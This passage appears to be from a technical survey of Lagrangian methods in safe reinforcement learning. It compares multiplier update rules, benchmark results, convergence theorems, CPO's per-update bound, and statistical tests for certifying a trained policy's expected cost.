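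The policy is trained on discounted cost, while the multiplier is updated on the undiscounted total, which is what the budget limits. The critics discount at $\gamma=0.99$, so a collision 500 steps ahead has a weight of less than 0.01. Spoor and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so that $\lambda=1$ weights the two equally. A fixed $\lambda$ in their study therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of reward per unit of cost, and their multipliers are not comparable with the theoretical bound $H/\zeta$.

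### The theoretical algorithm and PPO-Lag compared

The theory column describes the 2022 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues. The column's numbers are for the robot, with a margin of 20 and a run of 35,000 episodes, the same length as the runs of Spoor and colleagues.

| | Ghosh and colleagues | PPO-Lag in Spoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Ridge regression on all past episodes, with given features | Networks trained on the latest 20 episodes |
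| Optimism bonus | Raises reward estimates and lowers cost estimates where data are scarce | None |
| Policy update | Explicit softmax formula at every visited state | Clipped gradient steps |
| Cost used to update $\lambda$ | The cost critic's estimate | Measured episode cost |
| Step size for $\lambda$ | $\xi/(H\sqrt K)$, about 0.0005 per episode | 0.035 per 20 episodes |
| Range of $\lambda$ | 0 to $2H/\zeta$, here 100 | No upper limit by default |
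| Result | Bounds on totals over all policies in the run | The last network, with costs averaged over the last 5% of training |

Some users do cap $\lambda$. In *RECREG* (2026), the PPO-Lag baseline caps it at 100, a value not derived from a margin, and starts it at 10 or 100, so some runs begin at the cap.

### 2,480 runs on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues used four navigation tasks, in which a simple robot drives around a plane, and four velocity tasks, in which a simulated walker must move fast without breaking a speed limit. They first trained with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each task and plotted how return varies with cost. From these curves they estimated the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that should meet a given cost limit. They then compared three methods at two limits per task: the fixed $\lambda^*$, the gradient rule in step 5, and a PID controller. With ten random seeds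 per setting, this makes $8\times(25+3\times2)\times10=2{,}480$ runs.

The table gives mean costs over the last 5% of training, with costs above the limit in bold.

| Task | Limit | Fixed $\lambda^*$ | Gradient rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | **27.5** |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | **25.5** | **25.5** | **30.8** |
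| PointButton1 | 10 | **11.4** | 7.8 | **15.6** |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 14.1 | **26.7** | 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | **11.9** | 8.9 | **10.7** |
| PointPush1 | 25 | **28.1** | **25.4** | 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | **26.6** |
| Hopper | 400 | **428.9** | 357.8 | 347.5 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | **29.8** |
| Walker2d | 400 | **410.2** | 381.7 | **417.8** |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
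| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | **27.8** | 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | **506.3** | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The gradient rule met the limit in 12 of 16 cases and never missed by more than 3. The other two methods met it in 9 cases each and sometimes missed by much more. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall, because the ranking changes between tasks and between limits on the same task.

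How much a tighter limit reduces return also varies by task. When the limit went from 25 to 10, the gradient rule's return fell from 22.8 to 6.6 on PointGoal1 but hardly changed on PointCircle1. The estimated $\lambda^*$ at a limit of 25 ranges from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1, so a value tuned on one task is of little use on another.

Even the estimated $\lambda^*$ often gives a cost that differs from the limit. On PointCircle1, the value chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute this gap to smoothing in their estimated curves. Another possible cause is a tie between a low-cost and a high-cost policy, like the one between the robot's two routes.

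### Why runs with the same settings differ

The clearest sign of such a tie is HalfCheetah at a cost limit of 400. With the multiplier fixed, the mean cost over ten seeds was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. An episode's cost is between 0 and 1,000, so the largest possible standard deviation for a mean of 284 is about 450. Roughly three of the runs must therefore have broken the speed limit almost constantly, and the other seven hardly ever. In the table, this counts as meeting the cost limit, but an engineer who trained one policy would have had about a 30% chance of getting a very unsafe one.

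Returns can vary just as much. On Ant at a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier gave a mean return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while the gradient rule gave 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. They built a fast simulator with eight safety tasks and trained eight algorithms, seven of them safe RL methods, with 20 seeds per task. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower than with 20 seeds. Differences of 10% or 20% between methods in five-seed comparisons, which are common in this field, may therefore be noise.

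### Why average costs end up near the limit

The gradient rule's good record on average cost has a simple explanation, which follows from step 5 alone. Adding up the updates over $n$ rounds gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{k}\big(\text{cost}_k-b\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}}{0.035\,n}.$$

The last 5% of training is about 87 rounds. If $\lambda$ rises by 1 in that time, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.33. If $\lambda$ doesn't rise, the average cost can't exceed the limit. These bounds hold no matter how inaccurate the critics are, but they are only approximate for implementations that pass the overrun through an optimizer such as Adam.

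A final average near 25 therefore shows that the policy responded to $\lambda$ and that $\lambda$ settled, but not that the cost critic was accurate. It also measures only net violation, so the alternating robot would average 25 too.

The results of Tomilin and colleagues fit this explanation, in which feedback from measured costs can correct for many faults in the learner but can't raise the reward of a poorly trained policy. PPO-Lag ended within the cost limit on 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method they tested, and its cost stayed close to the limit across most hyperparameter settings. Its reward was much less robust. It had the highest reward among safe methods in only two combinations. On one task, reducing the PPO clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lag and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

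The final average also doesn't show whether a method exceeded the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues analysed the training of four safe methods on their Humanoid Velocity task. All four ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier.

### Controlling λ with PID

The gradient rule in step 5 is a form of integral control, since $\lambda$ is proportional to the accumulated overrun. Its weakness is delay, as in the earlier example where $\lambda$ overshot while PPO was still changing routes. The rule raises $\lambda$ until the overrun reaches zero, so $\lambda$ is highest just as the policy becomes safe. The policy then overcorrects, and the cycle can repeat.

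In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding two terms from the PID controllers used in engineering:

$$\lambda_k=\Big[K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\big[\text{cost}_k-\text{cost}_{k-1}\big]_+\Big]_+ .$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the current overrun and $I_k$ the accumulated overrun. The proportional term disappears as soon as the policy is back at the limit. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

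Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, $K_P=K_I=10^{-4}$ and $K_D=0$, which they describe as the most common in practice. With this setting, an overrun of 20 adds only 0.002 through the proportional term, so the controller is in effect an integral controller with a gain 350 times smaller than that of the gradient rule. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, an overrun of 17.5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.00175 per round, or about 3 over the whole run. Starting from 1, $\lambda$ would reach about 4, while the estimated $\lambda^*$ is 4.67. The gradient rule would go from 1 to 4.67 in six rounds. This calculation ignores larger overruns early in training, but it suggests that the PID runs exceeded the limit because $\lambda$ rose too slowly, not because they oscillated.

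Other studies report different results for PID. In Tomilin and colleagues' training curves, PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lag on every task where either method violated it, but its final policies were within the limit in 79% of combinations, compared with 96% for PPO-Lag. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used the same software library as Spoor and colleagues and the same limit of 25 on a PointGoal task. Its PID runs had a return of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1, whereas Spoor and colleagues' had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8. The most likely reason is that the controller gains differed. Published PID baselines can therefore behave very differently from one another.

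### Proposals from 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with existing Lagrangian methods, the delay of integral control and the sensitivity of PID to its gains. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything that changes the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance, which it estimates and cancels. The final formula is still a PID rule, but it sets one gain from how sharply the measured costs change during training, and it compares the cost with a moving target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts 40 above the limit and the target moves at the default-sized rate of 0.1 per update, the target is still 29 above the limit after ten updates and 1.6 above it after fifty.

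In the best cases, they report reductions of 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. On the RacecarGoal task, PPO exceeded the limit in 81% of training with the gradient rule, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. With TD3 on the same task, the rate fell only from 75% to 71%. In an ablation with PPO, the violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the adaptive gain, so both changes matter. But the baselines also vary a lot. The violation rate of TRPO with the gradient rule on RacecarGoal is 64% in one of their tables and 87% in another.

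**Steepness.** Belouadah and colleagues also blame delay, but add that the usual correction ignores how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy's weights. Where the cost is steep, a correction overshoots, and where it is flat, recovery is slow. Their method, CSPO, adds a term to the multiplier whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget by $g>0$:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,g}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

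With $\alpha=0.3$ and an overrun of 10, the extra term is 0.75 if the gradient has norm 2 and 0.03 if it has norm 10. It disappears as soon as the policy is safe, whereas an accumulated sum takes time to fall.

On nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, CSPO met the limit on all nine and PPO-Lag met it on five. On PointGoal, both stayed within the limit, with a return of 23.8 for CSPO and 21.8 for PPO-Lag. On HalfCheetah, the older method FOCOPS met the limit with a return of 2,871, compared with CSPO's 2,008. CSPO used one value of $\alpha$ for navigation and another for locomotion, and Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate cost gradients.

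**A rough objective and a bad cost critic.** Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, start from the learned critics. The score $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ is an irregular function of the action, and when $\lambda$ is updated from an inaccurate cost critic, the irregularities move around. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise, follows the gradient of this score and so inherits its faults. Their method, ALGD, uses an augmented Lagrangian, in which the price of an action depends on its own estimated cost:

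$$\big[\lambda+\rho\,(Q_c(s,a)-b)\big]_+ .$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the effective multiplier is 3 for an action 4 units over the budget and 0 for one 2 units under it. Cheng and colleagues state that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it could change an optimal policy that mixes low-cost and high-cost actions, because at a positive optimal multiplier the two objectives agree only for actions whose cost is exactly $b$.

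The ALGD paper presents its gains as training curves. With the same diffusion policy, the multiplier $\lambda$ oscillated under the standard Lagrangian, while the augmented Lagrangian reached the safety threshold sooner and let $\lambda$ fall to zero. Adding the augmented Lagrangian to SAC, which uses a simpler Gaussian policy, did not help consistently. ALGD still relies on learned cost estimates, averaged over several critics.

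*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song et al., 2026) points to an instability in the Lagrange multiplier that can occur even without estimation error. If the policy is held fixed and the cost budget is 25, the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian is 0 when the cost is 24.9 and the largest allowed value when it is 25.1. Gradient steps soften this jump, but the multiplier can still oscillate as the policy reacts. The paper's method, SDLA, makes the multiplier respond continuously to the average cost and to the cost of the trajectories with the highest returns. It starts to penalize a policy before the average cost reaches the budget. If all trajectories have the same cost, the penalty starts at half the budget. On HASARD, a set of first-person video game tasks, SDLA with PPO earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within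 the budget.

*SGPC* describes a related problem in which $\lambda$ falls once the policy is safe, and the reward term then makes the policy unsafe again. It adds a second multiplier that never decreases.

### Which assumption failed?

Only some of the possible causes of a missed limit can be ruled out from the published numbers. On PointGoal1, all three methods exceeded the limit of 25. But when the limit was 10, the gradient rule reached a mean cost of 9.1 on the same task with the same network architecture. The policy class therefore contains policies with a mean cost about 16 below the limit of 25, so neither a missing Slater margin nor a network too small to be safe explains why the methods exceeded that limit.

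The cost critic is harder to judge, because adjusting $\lambda$ to measured costs hides some of its errors. If the critic underestimates every cost difference by half, the policy reacts half as strongly to cost, and $\lambda$ rises to about twice the value it would have with an accurate critic. The final cost is close to the limit in both cases. The underestimation that Gao and colleagues measured could therefore be present in all of these runs without affecting their final costs. A higher $\lambda$ would not cancel errors that differ between states, such as failing to recognize a particular hazard, but these errors would mostly show up as lost reward.

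Two versions of SAC-Lag, an off-policy method, provide a rough test of how much this feedback matters. The version in *SGPC* updates $\lambda$ from the learned cost critic. It exceeded the cost limit of 25 on four of eight tasks, and on HalfCheetah its mean cost was 195, with a standard deviation of 389. Tomilin and colleagues' version updates $\lambda$ from measured episode costs, and it met the same limit on all four tasks they tried. This is what one would expect if errors in the cost critic were causing bad updates to $\lambda$. But the studies used different simulators and tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps, compared with one to three million in *SGPC*, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic.

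Comparing CSPO with PPO-Lag measures the effect of CSPO's extra term, since the two are otherwise identical. Comparing ALGD with and without the augmented Lagrangian measures the effect of the penalty. Neither experiment shows whether the network could represent the true costs or the backups of its own estimates. The theory that accompanies such methods often assumes that the approximation is accurate. For example, *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a damping term to the update of $\lambda$ and proves convergence assuming that PPO's approximation error vanishes.

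A cleaner experiment would train PPO-Lag twice in a simulator with the same seeds, once with the learned cost critic and once with cost advantages computed by restarting the simulator from each visited state and averaging many runs. Any difference in reward or in violations during training would come from the cost critic. Repeating the comparison with several network sizes would help show whether the critic's errors come from too small a function class or too little data. If the two versions behaved alike, the oscillations would have to come from the policy update, the multiplier or noise in the measured costs.

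## Which guarantees can be stated for a trained network

An average cost near the limit in a benchmark is evidence about a method, but it guarantees nothing about the network produced by a particular run. Theorems for neural critics don't provide that guarantee either, because they bound averages over a whole run. Four other kinds of result come closer: a theorem that a suitable Lagrange multiplier for the cost exists, a proof that training converges if the multiplier changes slowly enough, a bound on how far one update can raise the cost above the limit, and a statistical test of the finished network.

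### The right price exists

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that if rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater margin is positive, then

$$\max_{\pi:\,V_c^\pi\le b}V_r^\pi\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda),$$

so strong duality holds even with continuous states and actions. On a plot of the best achievable reward against the budget, the two-route example gives a straight line from 10 at a budget of 0 to 20 at a budget of 50. In general the curve is concave, because policies can be mixed, and the slope of its tangent at $b$ is the optimal multiplier, here 0.2.

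The maximum runs over all policies, and a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore define a class as $\varepsilon$-universal if, for any policy, some setting of the weights gives action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, in every state. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the right-hand side above, computed for such a class, falls short of the true optimum by at most

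$$(1+\lambda_\varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier after tightening the budget by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Take $\gamma=0.99$ and a discounted margin of 2. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss is at most 5.4 out of a possible 100. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 101 and vacuous, and with $\varepsilon=0.02$ the tightening uses up the whole margin.

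Most deep agents with continuous actions can't get near these values because their policy networks output the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a hazard lies straight ahead and the best policy steers hard left or hard right with equal probability. A Gaussian has one peak, so it can either match one of the two directions or spread over both and the hazard between them. The Gaussian policy's $\varepsilon$ is about 1, and a wider network would not reduce it. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the usual policy classes are not universal for this reason.

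Their theorem about training also assumes that, for every $\lambda$, the reinforcement learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best Lagrangian in the class. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that this is an oracle for a nonconvex problem, and that it is unclear how to obtain the solution. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns the best Lagrangian at the final $\lambda$ and not the cost of the final policy. In the two-route example, the short route attains the best Lagrangian at $\lambda=0.2$ even though its cost is twice the budget.

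Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a grid with two bridges to the goal, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact planner maximized the Lagrangian at each step, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single policy gradient step replaced the planner, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging grid cells into coarser blocks widened the gap, and with very coarse blocks the agent failed to learn the task.

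Finding the optimal multipliers can be delicate with neural networks, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as relatively simple compared with solving the underlying learning problem. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties on cost. A penalty of 1 led to massive costs, and a penalty of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn any reward. The theorem guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists but does not specify how narrow the range of workable values around it is.

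### Convergence when the price moves slowly

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyses learning at several speeds. If the multiplier changes slowly enough, it is effectively constant while the policy learns, and its updates respond to a policy that has already settled. *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, 2012) develops an algorithm with function approximation for long-run average costs under inequality constraints.

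The version closest to deep safe RL is RCPO, by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. It has three speeds, with the critic fastest and the multiplier slowest. For the policy and the multiplier, the step sizes $\eta_\pi$ and $\eta_\lambda$ in update $k$ must satisfy

$$\sum_k\eta_\pi=\sum_k\eta_\lambda=\infty,\qquad\sum_k\big(\eta_\pi^2+\eta_\lambda^2\big)<\infty,\qquad\frac{\eta_\lambda}{\eta_\pi}\to0.$$

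For example, the step sizes $\eta_\pi=k^{-0.6}$ for the policy and $\eta_\lambda=1/k$ for the multiplier satisfy these conditions. After 10,000 updates, the multiplier's step size is 2.5% of the policy's, and the ratio keeps falling. Under these conditions and some standard stability assumptions, the weights and the multiplier converge with probability 1 to a fixed point, which may be only locally optimal.

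Whether that point meets the budget depends on another assumption, that every local minimum of the cost is within budget. This is plausible for a limit on motor torque, Tessler and colleagues' example, since a robot that applies no torque is always within the limit. It can fail for driving. Suppose one weight sets the steering angle. Hard left gives 40 hazard steps, hard right gives 10, and the angles in between cross the middle of the hazard and give 60. With a budget of 25, a robot that starts on the left stays there while $\lambda$ climbs, because every small change of angle raises its cost. Ding and colleagues prove that the set of weights that meet a constraint need not be convex, so convexity can't rule out such local minima. Tessler and colleagues say that when the assumption fails, the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach some stationary point, and the constraint acts only as a regularizer.

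Deep agents don't meet the step-size conditions either. Spoor and colleagues note that automatic multiplier updates don't guarantee that the cost limit is met. They used constant learning rates of 0.035 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the networks. These rates alone don't show how fast the multiplier changes relative to the policy, because the policy can take about 400 gradient steps per multiplier update. But constant rates violate the second condition, and their ratio never shrinks.

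Tessler and colleagues came closer to the learning rates the proof requires in their robot experiments. Their multiplier's learning rate was 600 times smaller than the policy's, though the decay they added would lower it by only 0.1% over a million updates. Their critic learned at half the policy's rate, although the proof requires the critic to learn fastest. Three of the six robots finished slightly above the 25% torque limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%.

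Even with the right step sizes, the theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the number of updates needed to reach a safe policy. Ding and colleagues prove a finite rate for their own method, but the proof assumes a softmax policy with one weight per state-action pair and exact gradients. The average reward loss after $T$ updates is at most $7/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound falls below the trivial $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ only after 490,000 updates.

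### A bound on each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, has no slowly moving multiplier. It solves a small constrained problem at every update. The new policy maximizes the estimated reward advantage subject to

$$V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le b,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The left side of the first condition predicts the new policy's cost from those states. The new policy will visit somewhat different ones, and the theorem bounds the resulting error:

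$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound holds for any policy class, including neural networks, so it is the only one of the four theorems that applies to each policy during training.

The allowed overrun is too large to be useful. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$, which makes it about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_c$. If the new policy adds half a hazard step to the expected future cost in a single state, so that $\epsilon_c=0.5$, the bound permits an overrun of 2,800, even though the discounted cost can't exceed 200 when each step costs at most 1. Reducing the overrun to 1 at that $\epsilon_c$ would take a $\delta$ of about $1.3\times10^{-9}$, some eight million times smaller than theirs. In practice $\epsilon_c$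 tends to shrink along with $\delta$, but a small $\delta$ doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon_c$, because $\epsilon_c$ is a maximum over states and the trust region limits only the average policy change.

Achiam and colleagues know this, and they also derive an update guaranteed to satisfy the constraint exactly, but set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which constrains the cost of individual states, drops its own theoretical coefficients for the same reason.

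The theorem also assumes that the current policy's advantages and cost are known exactly. At $\gamma=0.995$, an error of 0.01 in the average cost advantage shifts the predicted cost by 2, and Gao and colleagues found that CPO's cost critics consistently underestimated the cost. The implementation then linearizes the constraint and checks the result only against sample estimates. If the current policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that the problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost, and the bound doesn't cover that step.

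CPO still did well in its original experiments on five combinations of robot and task. It kept the cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual baseline with equivalent trust-region steps often over- or undershot. On one task, the baseline's cost spiked at around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and $\lambda$ could not rise fast enough. Starting $\lambda$ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. On four of the five combinations, CPO constrained a padded cost, which added the learned probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Without the padding, it slightly exceeded the limit. Part of its safety therefore came from a heuristic margin that the theorem does not include.

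Later methods keep this structure. C-TRPO, as Belouadah and colleagues describe it, builds the constraint into the divergence that defines the trust region, which makes updates conservative near the budget. C-TRPO also switches to a recovery step when the policy is unsafe. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses surrogates computed only from samples of the current policy.

### Testing the frozen network

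The remaining option ignores how training went. An engineer stops training, fixes the weights, runs $n$ fresh episodes and averages their costs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average is misleading. For episode costs between 0 and $R$, the true expected cost exceeds the observed average by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2/R^2}$. With $R=1{,}000$, a tolerance of $t=5$ and 95% confidence,

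$$n=\frac{R^2\ln20}{2t^2}\approx59{,}915.$$

If the average over that many episodes is at most 20, the engineer can state that the network's expected cost is at most 25. A network whose expected cost is above 25 would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

That is 60 million steps, compared with 35 million for a whole training run in the study by Spoor and colleagues. Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it allows for the worst case, in which every episode costs either 0 or 1,000. An *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the spread that the test episodes actually show. The bound of Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states it, gives a tolerance of

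$$t=\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

when rescaled to costs between 0 and $R$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the sample and $\alpha=0.05$ is the allowed chance of error. If $\hat\sigma$ is 25, about 2,400 episodes are enough. The first term then accounts for only 1.4 of the 5 units of tolerance. The second, which comes from the range, accounts for the other 3.6.

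| Standard deviation of episode cost | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 59,900 | 2,400 | 70 |
| 100 | 59,900 | 5,900 | 1,100 |
| 400 | 59,900 | 50,600 | 17,300 |

The last column shows what a textbook confidence interval would require. It is not a guarantee, because 70 episodes can easily miss a rare episode with very high cost, and the sample would then understate the spread.

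The test needs none of the five assumptions, so a deep agent can meet its requirements. The episodes must be independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. The tested policy must be the deployed one, including its randomness, and the engineer must choose the network before seeing the test episodes. If ten training runs give ten candidates and the engineer wants to pick any that passes, each test needs an error probability of 0.005, which raises the number of episodes required by the empirical Bernstein bound from 2,400 to about 3,900 per candidate.

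Passing the test does not show whether another network could earn more reward within the same budget. The test also leaves out three things that matter for safety.

A training run that averages 60 hazard steps per episode over its first 5,000 episodes exceeds a budget of 25 per episode by a total of 175,000 steps, and the final network can still meet that budget.

**Changed environments.** If one site in twenty has a layout in which the robot spends 500 steps in hazards, an average of 15 at the other sites becomes about 39 overall. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is no longer zero when the transition probabilities are uncertain, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't carry over to training for a range of environments.

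**Rare severe events.** A budget on expected cost allows a few very costly episodes, and the test may miss them. An event that happens once in 10,000 episodes has a 79% chance of not appearing in 2,400 test episodes. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 1,000 episodes, the engineer needs about 3,000 test episodes without the event. For less than once in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000. The cost function also has to distinguish a serious collision from a brief visit to a hazard.

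### Putting the test inside the algorithm

Seldonian algorithms include a test of this kind in the learning process. The user specifies a constraint and an acceptable probability of failure, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data support it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) traces the idea to its authors' earlier work on digital marketing. The algorithms in that work learned from a fixed batch of data and guaranteed an expected return above a chosen floor with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user picks $\delta$. If the floor is the return of the policy already in use, this is high-confidence policy improvement. For a cost budget of 25, the return would be the negative of the cost and the floor would be $-25$.

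Learning from a batch avoids running an unsafe candidate, but the algorithm has to evaluate the new policy using episodes from an old one. A standard method weights each episode by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to generate its actions. If the new policy is 1% more likely to choose each action in a 1,000-step episode, the weight is about 21,000. The range $R$ in the bounds above grows by the same factor, so this method suits short episodes much better than the robot's.

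*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian design to RLHF. The algorithm splits the data in two, selects a candidate model on one part, and uses the other to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, it returns "No Solution Found". The split keeps the candidate independent of the test data, as does choosing a network before collecting test episodes. Trying new candidates on the same test data until one passes would invalidate the stated confidence.

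*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. Anyone who buys a robot with its controller installed has such a policy. Conformal policy control is meant for that case, and it starts from a risk tolerance that the user states, so nobody has to tune a penalty by trial and error. The buyer can also test the frozen network, but if the controller is unsafe, the test can only reject it.
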